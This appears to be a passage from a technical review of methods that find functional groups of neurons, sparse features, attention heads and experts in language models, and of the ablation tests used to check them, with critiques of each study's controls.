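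Shafran and colleagues tested the method on several layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, with 100 to 400 groups per layer. A language model described each group from the texts that activated it most strongly, then wrote five sentences that matched the description and five neutral ones. More than 75% of the groups responded more strongly to the matching sentences. A group with a meaningless description would pass about half the time, so this is a weak test. Existing SAEs gave comparable results.

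When the researchers amplified a group while the model continued the words "I think that", the text also moved towards the group's concept. The groups steered the text better than SAE features did, and better than directions that a supervised method derived from labelled examples.

Shafran and colleagues also found that related concepts can share neurons. For example, the days of the week share a core set, while each day has additional neurons of its own. When they applied the method again to the groups it had found, specific concepts such as JavaScript and Python combined into broader ones such as programming. A partition could put all the neurons for the days in one module or separate the days, but it could not show that the days share a core.

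Letting groups share neurons makes them harder to identify and test. The researcher has to choose k and how many weights to keep, and different random starting points can produce different groups. Ablating a group to test it also disrupts other groups that share its neurons. The published method works on one layer at a time, so it misses groups that span several layers.

### Decomposing the weights

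Parameter decomposition avoids treating the neuron as a basic unit at all. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide each of a model's weight matrices W into a sum of simpler matrices:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each term, called a subcomponent, reads one direction, v_c, and writes to another, u_c. A subcomponent can involve many neurons, and several subcomponents can share one neuron's weights. A correction term makes up any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and the original weights.

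The method aims to use as few subcomponents as possible for each token. An additional network estimates each subcomponent's importance, from 0 to 1. The method then weakens the less important subcomponents in various combinations and checks that the model's predictions barely change. It picks some combinations at random and searches for others that change the predictions most. Testing different combinations helps catch subcomponents that cancel each other out, where removing both might have no effect although removing either one alone would change the prediction.

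Braun and colleagues report that their method balances sparsity and accuracy better than transcoders, which replace a model's MLPs with sparse approximations. It also splits one feature into several less often. They found interpretable computations that span several attention heads, which a parcellation of MLP neurons would miss.

So far, they have applied the method only to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, about 120 times smaller than Llama-3.1-8B. The decomposition also requires its own training run, whereas parcellation only needs recorded activations. Subcomponents still have to be grouped into modules, because each belongs to a single weight matrix and a mechanism can span several. Braun and colleagues introduced a clustering step for this but rarely used it, because the subcomponents were usually interpretable on their own. The step groups parameters that the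 model repeatedly uses together because they may belong to the same mechanism, which is similar to the reasoning behind parcellation.

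## Groups found by co-activation in language models

Researchers have grouped the neurons of language models by joint activity since at least 2020, when Dalvi and co-authors clustered correlated neurons in BERT and XLNet. In 2022, Zhang and colleagues used a procedure called MoEfication to sort T5's neurons into experts. MoEfication can apply balanced partitioning to a co-activation graph of MLP neurons, which gives experts of equal size.

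More recent studies look for groups with a recognisable function. One divides its graph the same way as the parcellation recipe, but its nodes are SAE features.

### Connected components of sparse features

Deng and colleagues, who used thresholding and connected components, wanted to find the parts of Gemma 2 2B that represent a concept such as China or a relation such as "capital city of". They started from a single prompt, which gave the capitals of Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia and ended with "The capital city of China is". The procedure has five steps:

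1. Run the prompt and record the activations of the SAE features on the residual stream. Each layer has 16,384 features.
2. Keep a feature if it is among the five most active in its layer on at least one token.
3. Correlate the kept features in each layer with those in the next layer, across the tokens of the prompt, and link every pair with a correlation above 0.9.
4. Remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens in general text, along with any feature that has no links left.
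5. Collect the connected components by breadth-first search, ignoring the direction of the links.

Step 2 makes the graph very small. A prompt of 30 tokens leaves at most 150 features in each layer.

Apart from the unit, the main differences from the recipe are in step 3. Each correlation is computed over one prompt, so the components describe that prompt and are not a fixed division of the model. Links join only features in adjacent layers, so two features in the same layer can share a component only through features in adjacent layers.

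Linking adjacent layers makes components harder to interpret because the residual stream carries information forward. A direction that represents China in one layer may still be there several layers later, and the SAE at each layer may have its own feature for it. Those features would be almost perfectly correlated even if no layer did anything with the information, so a component could be one signal recorded at many points. This is compatible with the results, in which eight of the ten country components began in the first layer and the one for China spanned nearly all the layers.

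The short prompts also affect the correlations. In the example, "China" appears once, so features that fire only on that word correlate perfectly, while features that respond to "capital", which appears four times, follow a different pattern. The threshold may therefore mostly sort features by the words they fire on. This would separate a concept from a relation quite well, but it wouldn't show that the features in a group work together.

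Deng and colleagues switched off each component and measured the KL divergence to see which ones mattered. For most prompts, two or three components had a much larger effect than the rest.

Published descriptions of the features were a poor guide to what these components did. No component for the prompts about Spain had a description that mentioned Spain, and some components for the word "beautiful" included features described as being about Scotland. For the country questions, the researchers therefore chose components by how removing them changed the answer. The intact model gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Without the China component, its top answers were Madrid (39%), Warsaw (10%) and Rome (9.5%), so it still named capitals, but of the wrong countries. Without the capital component, its most likely next words included "the", "China", "Beijing" and "Shanghai".

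### Steering with components

Deng and colleagues then tried to produce specific wrong answers. They ablated a component that matched the prompt and amplified another, raising each feature in the second component in proportion to its highest recorded activation. In one test, they asked the model for China's language while ablating the China component and amplifying the Nigeria component. The model gave "English", Nigeria's official language, a probability of 71%, and Yoruba and Igbo were also among its top five answers.

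The three tasks were to give three facts about each of ten countries, translate eleven words into three languages, and transform eight verbs in five ways, such as into the past tense. The test prompts contained no worked examples, unlike the prompts that produced the components. The table shows how often the model gave the answer that matched the amplified components.

| Task | New concept | New relation | Both new |
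|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Word translation | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The success rates on country facts were similar in the larger Gemma 2 9B, at 93%, 97% and 92%.

Verbs were much harder. The researchers never got the model to switch to antonyms or past tenses. They got synonyms in only 2% of attempts when they changed both the verb and the transformation, and never when they changed only the transformation. They suggest that attention heads may represent such relations better. Some of the verb components also seemed to represent something other than the verb. When the researchers tried to get the past tense of "sink", the model produced "sought" and "slid", so the component may have represented words beginning with "s".

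Single features produced much of the effect on country facts. Steering with only the most influential feature for each concept or relation succeeded 83% of the time for a new concept or a new relation, and 75% of the time for both. Using whole components added 10 to 15 percentage points.

The country components were also fairly specific. With one of them ablated, the model still correctly answered all the questions about other countries and facts and all the verb questions, and it got 93% of the translations right. Ablating verb components harmed other tasks more, reducing accuracy to 73% on country facts and 64% on translations.

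The researchers selected components by hand, so these results do not show how well thresholding alone finds modules. For translations and verbs, no single component was enough, so they combined several that seemed relevant. For countries and translations, they kept only the features that recurred across prompts about the same concept or relation. They did not do this for verbs, because components specific to each prompt steered the model better. They propose automating the selection by taking the most influential components from each prompt and keeping what those components have in common, but leave this for future work.

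Their baseline was a single feature, so it is also unclear how much a random group of equally active features from the same layers would have changed the answers. Most other components from the same prompts had weak effects, which is some reassurance, but the researchers had picked the successful ones partly because their effects were strong.

The correlation threshold of 0.9 did not transfer well to transcoder features. Deng and colleagues found that 0.7 worked better for finding influential components. They also skipped the step that removes common features. The resulting components were very large, and those for different languages overlapped, so the researchers kept only the features unique to each language. Steering from one language to another then succeeded about 27% of the time. They attribute the failures partly to information that the transcoders don't capture. But lowering the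 threshold and keeping common features would probably also join unrelated groups.

An unfinished experiment on animals gave a more encouraging result. The researchers asked the model for the biological class, order and family of 26 species. A species' component from the class prompt was generally contained in its component from the order prompt, which was contained in its component from the family prompt. Clustering the species by how much their family components overlapped recovered the classes very accurately, but made notable mistakes at the finer levels. The groups thus reflected some real relationships between species, although the model answered some of the questions incorrectly.

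### Neurons grouped with texts

Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, took MLP neurons from every layer and assigned each to a single module, as parcellation does. They used a table with a row for each neuron and a column for each text, rather than a graph, and grouped the rows and columns at the same time. Each module is a group of neurons and the group of texts on which they are unusually active.

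The entry for a neuron and a text is the neuron's average absolute activation over the tokens in the text, after a rescaling that makes neurons comparable. If module k has n_k neurons and m_k texts, the method looks for the division with the highest value of

L = ξ × K / Σ 1/(n_k × m_k)

where K is the number of modules and ξ is the average entry for a neuron and a text in the same module. The second factor rewards modules of similar size. Suppose there are ten neurons and ten texts. Two modules with five of each make this factor 25. If one module has nine neurons and nine texts and the other has one of each, the factor is only about 2. The lopsided division would therefore win only if its average activation were more than twelve times as high.

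The algorithm starts from an ordinary clustering. It moves each neuron in turn to the module that gives the highest L, does the same for each text, and repeats both steps until nothing moves. The researcher has to choose K.

Yu and colleagues applied the method to three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, using 5, 10, 15 or 20 modules. It always reached a higher L than five other clustering methods, but this is a weak test because only their method is designed to maximise L. They also tested whether each module's average activity could predict a text's category, such as coding, mathematics or translation. With five modules in the 7B model, a simple classifier was right 60.0% of the time, compared with 52.5% for the best alternative. With twenty modules, the figures were 81.8% and 79.9%.

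The modules' names, such as "Algorithmic Programming", come from a language model's summaries of the texts that activated them most. The ten-module division of the 3B model had one module for programming, while the twenty-module division had separate ones for debugging and for software systems. Yu and colleagues see this as a hierarchy of functions. But a method that has to return twenty groups instead of ten must make finer divisions, and it would naturally make them between related kinds of text.

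These groups are much coarser than the ones parcellation is meant to find. Each model has at most twenty modules, so a module contains more than ten thousand neurons on average. The method also ignores which tokens activate a neuron within a text. Nothing in the method would lead it to put the six "an" neurons in their own group, since "an" appears in texts on every subject. The modules correspond more closely to topics than to mechanisms. The main experiments measure how informative the modules are, without ablating any of them.

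### Networks from brain-imaging methods

*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* uses independent component analysis (ICA), a standard method for fMRI data. It defines neurons as the numbers that each MLP adds to the residual stream, not the MLP's hidden units. By this definition, GPT-2 has 9,216 neurons.

ICA treats the recorded activity X as a mixture of a small number of hidden signals:

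X = AS

S contains the signals, which the algorithm makes as statistically independent as it can, and A contains the weights that link each unit to each signal. For each signal, the researchers kept the units whose weights passed a threshold and called them a functional network. This threshold applies to the link between a unit and a signal, whereas parcellation thresholds the link between two neurons. A unit can belong to several networks or to none, so the result is not a parcellation.

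To find out whether the networks recur, the researchers extracted ten template networks from a pool of news articles, encyclopedia entries, mathematical texts and code. They then analysed other texts one at a time and counted the networks whose Jaccard index with a template was above 0.2. GPT-2 had 2,716 matches, Qwen2.5-3B had 648 and ChatGLM3-6B had 19. The researchers believe that larger models divide their functions more finely and that ten networks per text are therefore too few to reveal the pattern. Alternatively, the networks in larger models may be less stable.

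In GPT-2, removing the networks reduced accuracy far more than removing random units. A version of the model trained to sort news articles by subject had an accuracy of 86.1%. Removing ten of the networks, which together had less than 2% of the units, lowered this to 55.6%, while removing a random 15% of the units lowered it only to 84.9%. The effect varied widely between networks. Removing one with 36 units lowered accuracy to 57.5%, while removing another with 37 units lowered it only to 85.4%.

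Removing random units may be too weak a control. In ICA, units with a large range of values tend to have large weights, unless the researcher rescales the units first. The networks could therefore contain many units that matter because their outputs are large, regardless of what the units have in common. A better control would be to remove random units with equally large outputs.

The results for the two larger models are harder to interpret. Their accuracy on the news task fell to almost zero, well below chance, because they could no longer write coherent answers. The paper reports the random control only for GPT-2.

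The researchers also tried keeping some networks and removing everything else. In GPT-2, keeping 830 units from 128 networks gave 84.6% accuracy on the news task. They conclude that about a tenth of the units can sustain acceptable performance. The test would be more informative about the networks if it included a comparison with a random tenth of the units.

### Maps of features across a large sample

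*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* grouped SAE features from all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B into 270 parcels. The researchers ran the model on questions and answers from many benchmarks and averaged each feature's activation over each sentence of the answers. They kept features that were active on more than 3% of the sentences, then dropped those that responded too broadly.

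The 3% rule may remove many specialised features. A feature that fires at random on one token in a thousand would be active in only about 2% of 20-token sentences, so the rule would exclude it from the map.

The clustering method resembles k-means. Let z be a feature's response profile across the sentences, in compressed form, and let μ be the average profile of a parcel. The cost of assigning the feature to that parcel is

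cost = 1 − cos(z, μ) + 0.01 × d

where d is the average number of layers between the feature and the parcel's members. Each feature goes to the parcel with the lowest cost. Being ten layers away costs as much as a drop of 0.1 in similarity, so parcels can span layers but tend to stay in one part of the model.

Unlike the recipe, this method matches a feature to a parcel by its resemblance to the average member, so a feature can't join just through a chain of neighbours. But it assigns every remaining feature to a parcel, even if the feature fits none of them well.

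The researchers tried 10 to 300 parcels in steps of ten. They scored each number by combining the gap statistic, which compares a clustering with what random data would produce, and a language model's ratings of how good and distinct the parcels' descriptions were. The best score was at 270, close to the top of the range. The combined score can rank the candidates but can't show that any of them is better than no division, because the researchers rescaled the gap statistic so that the worst candidate scored 0 and the best scored 1. Before rescaling, the gap statistic could in principle have shown whether the features form clusters at all.

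Several tests suggest that the parcels are meaningful, with varying strength:

- The texts that activated a parcel most strongly were more similar to each other (0.638 on average) than to the top texts of other parcels (0.433). A single feature would probably pass this test too, so it says little about the grouping.
- Descriptions of the parcels predicted which ones would be most active on 40 held-out datasets. They did so better than descriptions based on random clusters or on neurons. This is better evidence for the grouping, and also for using features instead of neurons.
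- Suppressing the parcels most closely linked to an ability, such as robustness to misleading input, lowered the probability of correct answers more than suppressing unrelated parcels. However, the researchers had already used the effects of such interventions to decide which parcels to link to which abilities.
- Amplifying a parcel tended to move the model's answers towards the parcel's description. For each example, the researchers counted the best result from several strengths of amplification and left out answers that didn't change, which makes the effect look larger than it would in ordinary use.

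The researchers matched parcels across Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama-3.1-8B by their descriptions. The matched parcels also had more similar activity than randomly paired ones, which the matching did not guarantee. But two parcels that both respond to computer code would be correlated in any pair of competent models, even if the models organise their computation differently.

*The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, by Deng and Jin, presents a second map that is closer to the idea of a co-activation graph. It uses transcoder features from the 270-million and 1-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3. Deng and Jin built a separate co-activation network from the 16,384 features in each MLP layer, using a million tokens of educational web text, and then found communities with the Leiden algorithm. Ruixuan Deng also worked on the components for countries and verbs.

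Deng and Jin were interested in whether the networks resemble those of the brain. They report that both models have four properties known from the cortex, at similar values:

- Features form communities.
- Short paths connect most features, while the neighbours of a feature are often linked to each other (a "small-world" network).
- A few features are hubs with a very large number of links.
- The pattern of co-activation differs from the pattern of wiring.

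They also describe the hubs and communities as interpretable, with meanings that range from the way words break into tokens to syntax and semantics.

Some of this resemblance may come from the shared method of analysis. Cantwell and colleagues showed that thresholding alone can produce triangles and hubs. The Leiden algorithm also returns communities even when a graph has no modules. The resemblance between models and cortex would mean more if it were clearly stronger than the resemblance of either one to a suitable random network.

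### Graphs that change with the text

*NeuroCogMap* and the connectome each combine many texts into one map. Zheng and colleagues instead built a separate graph for each text from dimensions of the residual stream. To test whether the differences between these graphs carry information, they trained a graph neural network, which takes a whole graph as its input, to predict the model's perplexity on each text. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. They did not divide the graphs into groups.

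In Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B, predicted and actual perplexity on new texts had a correlation of about 0.95. When the researchers kept only the strongest 1% of links, the correlation stayed above 0.71. A threshold can thus remove nearly all the links and keep much of the information about perplexity, which is mildly encouraging for parcellation. Simple properties of the graph did not help predict perplexity, since texts with very different perplexities could have the same total link strength and the same distribution of degrees.

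The graphs might predict perplexity because they reflect how the model processes a text, or merely because they reflect the text itself. Repetitive text, for example, is easy to predict and would also produce distinctive correlations. The graphs were already informative after only 8 steps of training, when a model has learned very little, which suggests the second explanation. To check this, one could predict perplexity from simple statistics of the text and see how much the graph adds.

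Zheng and colleagues also switched off units in GPT-2 according to their total link strength. Switching off the most strongly connected units raised perplexity by a factor of up to 263, while switching off the least connected had a far smaller effect. This adds to the evidence from Deng and colleagues that a parcellation without hubs leaves out some of the model's most important units.

### Comparisons with random groups

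The table sets out how each study differs from the recipe. The last column gives the main comparison behind each study's results.

| Study | Unit | Measure of joint activity | Grouping step | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | SAE features | Correlation within one prompt, adjacent layers only | Threshold and connected components | Single most influential feature |
| Yu and colleagues | MLP neurons | Average activity on each text | Neurons and texts divided together | Five other clustering methods |
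| *Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* | MLP outputs | Weight on a shared signal | Threshold on the weights, with overlaps allowed | Random units, in GPT-2 only |
| *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* | SAE features | Similarity of responses across sentences | Variant of k-means | Random clusters and unrelated parcels |
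| Deng and Jin | Transcoder features | Co-activation within each layer | Leiden algorithm | Networks in the cortex |
| Zheng and colleagues | Residual-stream dimensions | Correlation within one text and layer | None | Simpler predictors |

Two of the studies compare their groups with a null model, which keeps some properties of the real groups but is otherwise random. The ICA study removed random units, and *NeuroCogMap* described random clusters. Both comparisons favour the real groups.

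Even a perfect result on such a test would not show that the groups have boundaries. In the earlier example, a thousand neurons lie along a line that runs gradually from arithmetic to grammar. If the line were cut into ten equal stretches, each stretch would be easier to describe than a hundred neurons picked at random, and ablating it would do more selective damage, even though cuts at other points would have worked just as well.

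A harder test would compare the groups with others made from the same scores but with different boundaries. Yu and colleagues' comparison of clustering methods comes close to this. In the 7B model with twenty modules, k-means produced modules far more unequal in size than their own method did, yet it predicted the category of a text almost as well (79.3% compared with 81.8%). Changing the boundaries evidently preserves most of the information about topics. One would expect this if the neurons varied gradually, although twenty modules may also be too few to reveal any sharp boundaries.

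## Ablation tests of the groups

Xu, who grouped attention heads by co-activation, gives three possible explanations for such a group:

- The heads form a circuit. They perform some function jointly, and removing them damages it.
- The heads share an upstream driver, such as the same input, but add little to the output that other heads do not also supply.
- The heads all add a similar bias, which the rest of the network cancels. Removing them might even improve the predictions.

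All three can produce the same clusters, so Xu used ablation to tell them apart.

### Removing groups of attention heads

Xu removes a group by setting its heads' outputs to zero, then measures the model's accuracy, its loss, and the correct token's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability). The loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct next token, so a lower loss is better. Xu then removes five random groups of the same size. A group passes if removing it makes all three measures worse and at least one effect is well outside the range for the random groups.

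The first tests used two ordinary models with about a billion parameters each, Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B, on two sets of 2,000 texts. One set was natural text, and the other was artificial text in which a model could predict the next token by finding an earlier pattern and copying what came after it.

All four groups passed, one of them weakly. In the table, z is the difference between the group's effect and the average effect of the random groups, divided by the standard deviation of the random groups' effects.

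| Model and text | Heads in group | Change in loss | Average change for random groups | z for loss | z for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, artificial | 5 | +1.85 | +0.60 | 1.83 | −1.97 |
| Pythia, artificial | 25 | +2.69 | +1.47 | 2.05 | −1.16 |
| OLMo, natural | 10 | +1.44 | −0.12 | 36.4 | −50.6 |
| Pythia, natural | 9 | +0.05 | −0.24 | 1.95 | −9.9 |

The first group was the most compact, with five heads in OLMo's first layer. Removing them raised the loss slightly more than removing all 16 heads in that layer did (1.85 compared with 1.78). The group of 25 heads, scattered over seven layers of Pythia, passed the ablation test only weakly.

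The artificial texts make a poor test, though. Even intact, OLMo predicted the right token only 1% of the time, so no group of heads can have contributed much to its correct predictions. Removing the five heads raised its loss from 9.5 to 11.3, which is worse than the 10.8 it would get by giving equal probability to all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The increase could come from general disruption rather than the loss of one function.

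The results on natural text are more convincing. Removing the group lowered accuracy from 27.8% to 10.4% in OLMo and from 27.9% to 21.1% in Pythia. As Xu points out, the z-score of 36 mainly reflects how little the random groups differed from each other, since the damage was no greater than on the artificial texts.

But the comparison with random heads may have favoured the groups. On the artificial texts, Xu drew the random heads from the same layers as the group. On natural text, the random heads apparently came from anywhere in the model, while the groups were in OLMo's first two layers and Pythia's first four. If early heads matter more in general, many other groups of early heads might have passed the same test.

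### Reading the measurements

Pythia's result on natural text depended heavily on the measure. Ablating the group barely changed the loss but lowered the correct token's score by 3.00, with a z-score of −52.5. Xu concludes that the group does something specific and that later layers partly make up for its absence, and therefore recommends the score as the main measure.

The arithmetic suggests another explanation. If s(v) is the model's score for token v, then

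loss = ln Σ exp( s(v) ) − s(correct)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. The second part of the formula raised the loss by 3.00, yet the loss rose by only 0.05, so the first part must have fallen by 2.95. The scores of the competing tokens therefore fell almost as much as the correct one's. Lowering every score by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so most of this apparently enormous effect had no influence on the prediction. The drop in accuracy is better evidence that the group matters.

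Five random groups are also very few. A group no different from a random one would still do more damage than all five in one test out of six. All four groups did so, as measured by the loss. If the tests were independent, that would happen by chance only once in 1,296 times, so the four results together are more persuasive than any one of them. In the Pythia test with 25 heads, only 31 other heads remained in the seven layers, so any two random groups shared at least 19 heads.

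*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses a stricter test, comparing each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size. Every circuit outperforms all of its random sets. But *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) found that removing a known circuit does not always do significantly more damage than removing a random one of the same size.

Xu also used labels for the heads, such as "attends to the previous token", both to set the number of clusters and to help choose which cluster to test. Xu favoured groups with strong internal links, a moderate size and labelled heads of the same type. The tests therefore show that a researcher with prior knowledge can find groups that matter among the clusters, but they don't show how many of the clusters would pass.

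Even within the same model, the two sets of texts produced very different clusters. The two sets of clusters had an agreement score between 0.00 and 0.15, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance.

Xu also used ablation to check whether attention patterns reveal what heads do. Early in Pythia's training, the heads labelled as attending to the previous token already did so strongly, but removing them lowered the loss. In OLMo, the heads that would later attend to the first token gave it no special attention after two billion tokens of training, yet removing them already reduced accuracy far more than removing random heads. So what a unit responds to is an unreliable guide to its importance, even when the pattern is easy to interpret.

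### A group that failed

Xu's fifth test used OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router selects 8 of the 64 experts in each layer for each token. On natural text, the clusters of attention heads did not match the labels (score 0.006). Xu suspected that pooling texts with different routing hid the pattern, so Xu sorted the 2,000 texts into four sets by routing and clustered the heads separately in each.

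In one set of 637 texts, the match rose to 0.191. To check whether a random split would do as well, Xu made ten. The best match in each random split averaged 0.085 and never exceeded 0.151, so the routing had revealed some statistical structure.

Xu then removed the most isolated group from that set, which had 22 heads across eight layers. The loss fell by 0.65 on the 637 texts and by 1.25 on the others. Removing random heads also lowered the loss, but only by 0.08 and 0.20. If the group were a circuit for those 637 texts, removing it should have raised the loss on them and had less effect on the others. Xu interprets the heads' output as mostly noise that varies with the routing.

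Another possible reading is that the intact models were too confident in wrong answers, since random ablations lowered the average loss in all three tests on natural text. If so, an ablation could lower the loss by making a model less certain, without removing noise. The model's accuracy on the 637 texts barely changed.

The failure is also weak evidence about mixture-of-experts models in general. Only 2 of the 22 heads had a label, and Xu acknowledges that the group was less clean than most of the others. The statistical check compared the whole clustering with the labels, so it could not show that this particular group meant anything. The failure is still a useful warning, because the clustering had passed a careful test against chance.

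### Removing experts

Mixture-of-experts models allow another test, because their designers have already grouped the neurons into experts and the router's choices show which experts are active. In *From Observation to Intervention*, Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026) tested whether four statistics on this activity, including how often the router chose an expert and how large its outputs were, predict the effect of removing that expert. They studied OLMoE and two other models. At each of 200 token positions per layer, they removed the active expert that scored highest on a statistic, then the one that scored lowest, and compared the damage.

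None of the statistics reliably predicted the damage from ablation in any of the 60 combinations of model, layer and statistic. The average difference in damage was always less than 0.23 standard deviations, although the samples were too small to rule out weak effects.

Redundancy explains part of this. In the early and middle layers of OLMoE that Engmann and colleagues tested, removing seven of a layer's eight active experts raised the average loss by less than 0.09. In the last layer, removing two raised it by 0.16 and removing seven raised it by 0.43. The router's weight for an expert on a given token did predict damage in that last layer, but not in the earlier layers tested or in the other two models. An average over many texts can therefore hide when a unit matters, and this is a concern for any co-activation score calculated over a whole sample.

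Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026), in *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, removed groups of experts from Command A+, Cohere's 218-billion-parameter model. They formed six groups of 16 experts, one each for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning, from the experts that the router particularly favoured for that kind of text. They fixed the groups and the criteria before running any ablations. A group counted as a module if removing it hurt the model's performance on its own kind of text more than removing random experts did, and hurt performance on any other kind at most a third as much.

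Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Removing it raised the loss on Arabic Wikipedia articles by 1.80, far above the threshold of 0.64 set by the random groups. The next largest increase was 0.43, on English. Three groups passed if we ignore measurement uncertainty, but Spanish passed by only 0.002 and code failed by 0.009.

Removing five of the six groups did more damage to their own kind of text than removing random experts, so the failures mostly concerned selectivity. The failures also depended on how the researchers measured the damage. Removing the Spanish group was selective on one collection of texts, but on Wikipedia it also harmed Arabic. Removing the mathematics group lowered accuracy on both mathematics and general reasoning, but it looked selective when the researchers measured the probability the model gave to a written solution. The accuracy tests were small, with only 25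 mathematics problems.

The way Salomone and colleagues chose experts may have made modules harder to find. They appear to have selected 16 expert numbers and blocked the experts with those numbers in every layer. Expert 30 in one layer has no special connection to expert 30 in the next, so each group could have mixed specialised experts with unrelated ones.

Other studies found more specific effects. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) selects experts using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages but not in others. In GLM-4.5-Air, removing the selected experts left the model unable to answer 69 of 381 questions in any language. Removing experts selected for a different question was only slightly more disruptive than removing random ones. Comparing successes with failures gives this method information about the answer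 that ordinary activity statistics lack.

*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) argues that single OLMoE experts are useful units. It tested 30 experts on prompts written to match their descriptions. In most cases, the expert was the largest contributor to the expected word or among the top eight in its layer. On prompts written for other experts, the router did not activate it at all in 80% of cases. But only eight experts per layer are active at once, so ranking in the top eight shows little more than that the expert was active. The test also measured direct contributions to a word without removing the experts.

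### Testing neuron communities

Shilov and colleagues ran the largest ablation test of neuron groups, on Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each MLP neuron at the last token of a prompt by

attribution = | h × ∂ ln p / ∂h |

where h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's most likely next token. This is a linear estimate of how much ln p would change if the activation were zero.

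They checked the estimate against the addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues had found. The 40 neurons with the highest scores in the relevant layer included 17 of the 28 known neurons for ordinary addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

The full search used ten million prompts. It linked neurons that were often among the top five in their layers on the same prompts (a z-score of at least 8), then ran the Leiden algorithm at six resolutions. The researchers discarded groups of more than 128 neurons as too large.

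They then tested the remaining groups on new prompts. For a given prompt and a chosen set of the group's layers, a group had to pass three tests, each based on the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions:

1. Necessity. Removing the group's neurons in those layers must give a divergence of at least 0.7.
2. Sufficiency. Keeping the group and removing the other MLP neurons in those layers must give a divergence of at most 0.2.
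3. Layer necessity. Removing the group along with those other neurons must give a divergence of at least 0.7.

The second and third tests leave a few "always on" neurons in place. For a token the intact model was certain of, the two limits correspond to new probabilities of about 50% and 82%. The third test excludes layers that don't matter for the prompt, because any group would be sufficient there.

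At least one group passed on 10.3% of the new prompts. On 8.7%, a single group passed for a set of at least four layers, and on 3.3% for at least twelve. Groups of 16 or fewer neurons were enough for 6.7% of prompts.

These percentages do not measure how much of the model the groups explain. Attention and all the other MLP layers work normally during the tests, so a group accounts for only part of each prediction. A prompt also has many chances to count toward these percentages, because the researchers tried thousands of groups and, for each one, every unbroken stretch of its ordered list of layers. A group with neurons in ten layers has 55 such stretches.

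Shilov and colleagues shuffled neurons between groups, preserving each group's size and layers, to see how often groups would pass by luck. The shuffled groups covered about 3% of prompts. The real groups covered 10.3%, over three times as many, but some of those prompts would have passed without the right grouping.

### What the communities do

The "an" group is one of the clearest successes. The full group passed on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7% of these ended with the article "an".

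Removing six of the group's neurons changed predictions more (a median divergence of 4.99) than removing every neuron in their layers except four "always on" neurons (3.15). Some of the other neurons in those layers therefore probably work against the correct prediction, and do more harm when the six aren't there to outweigh them.

Other groups select "is" or "are" after "there", close brackets, or copy a file name from earlier in the text. One group of eight neurons helps with addition. A group of two stops the model from predicting "fraction" where it doesn't belong.

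The researchers had a language model sort 5,281 groups by function. The groups all came from a single resolution, and each had passed on at least ten prompts.

| Function | Share of groups | Share of covered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Common phrases | 42.3% | 31.3% |
| Suppressing particular tokens | 19.5% | 19.6% |
| Formatting | 9.3% | 19.4% |
| Topics | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Completing parts of words | 8.0% | 6.0% |
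| Retrieval and computation | 3.7% | 2.9% |
| Grammar | 2.9% | 15.3% |
| Other | 5.3% | 2.5% |

Shilov and colleagues caution that some labels may be wrong or too broad. If the labels are roughly right, most of the groups handle small, local word choices, and few resemble a module for a subject or a type of reasoning. Their method is likely to favour local word choices because it is based only on the next token. They also suggest that a model may benefit from dedicating neurons to frequent choices with one correct answer, but they did not test this.

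### Redundancy inside a group

Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 subsets of the six "an" neurons on 100 prompts. Each of the six is in a different layer, so the table identifies them by layer. In every test, the researchers removed the other MLP neurons in these six layers, except those that were always on.

| Neurons kept | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
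| Layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Layers 5 and 12 | About 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Layer 14 only | 0.68 |
| Layers 2, 8 and 13 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 produces most of the group's effect when the other five are removed, yet removing it alone makes almost no difference. A researcher who removed the six neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, because the neurons contribute unequally to the same result and can partly replace one another.

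The group that copies file names works differently. Removing one of its neurons, in layer 23, raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) found similar variation between groups of attention heads in models that process images and text. The study removed heads that make a model favour its prior knowledge over what an image shows, both as a group and one at a time. In Qwen-VL 7B, which had 21 such heads, 85.5% of the answers that changed when the whole group was removed stayed the same when any single head was removed. In PaliGemma 3B, the figure was only 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

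*The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) describes a more extreme case in two small Llama models. Removing any one, two or three of four critical neurons did mild damage, but removing all four increased perplexity by up to five or six orders of magnitude. Such a group would be necessary for almost any prompt, so necessity alone is not evidence of a specific function.

Redundancy also makes it hard to tell where a group ends. The "an" group can lose a member and still pass all three tests. It would also pass with a hundred extra neurons that were inactive on those prompts, since removing or keeping them would change nothing. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of particular neuron groups in three families of language models and found that more than one group can be sufficient. Ablation can therefore show that a group contains important neurons without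 showing that its boundary is in the right place.

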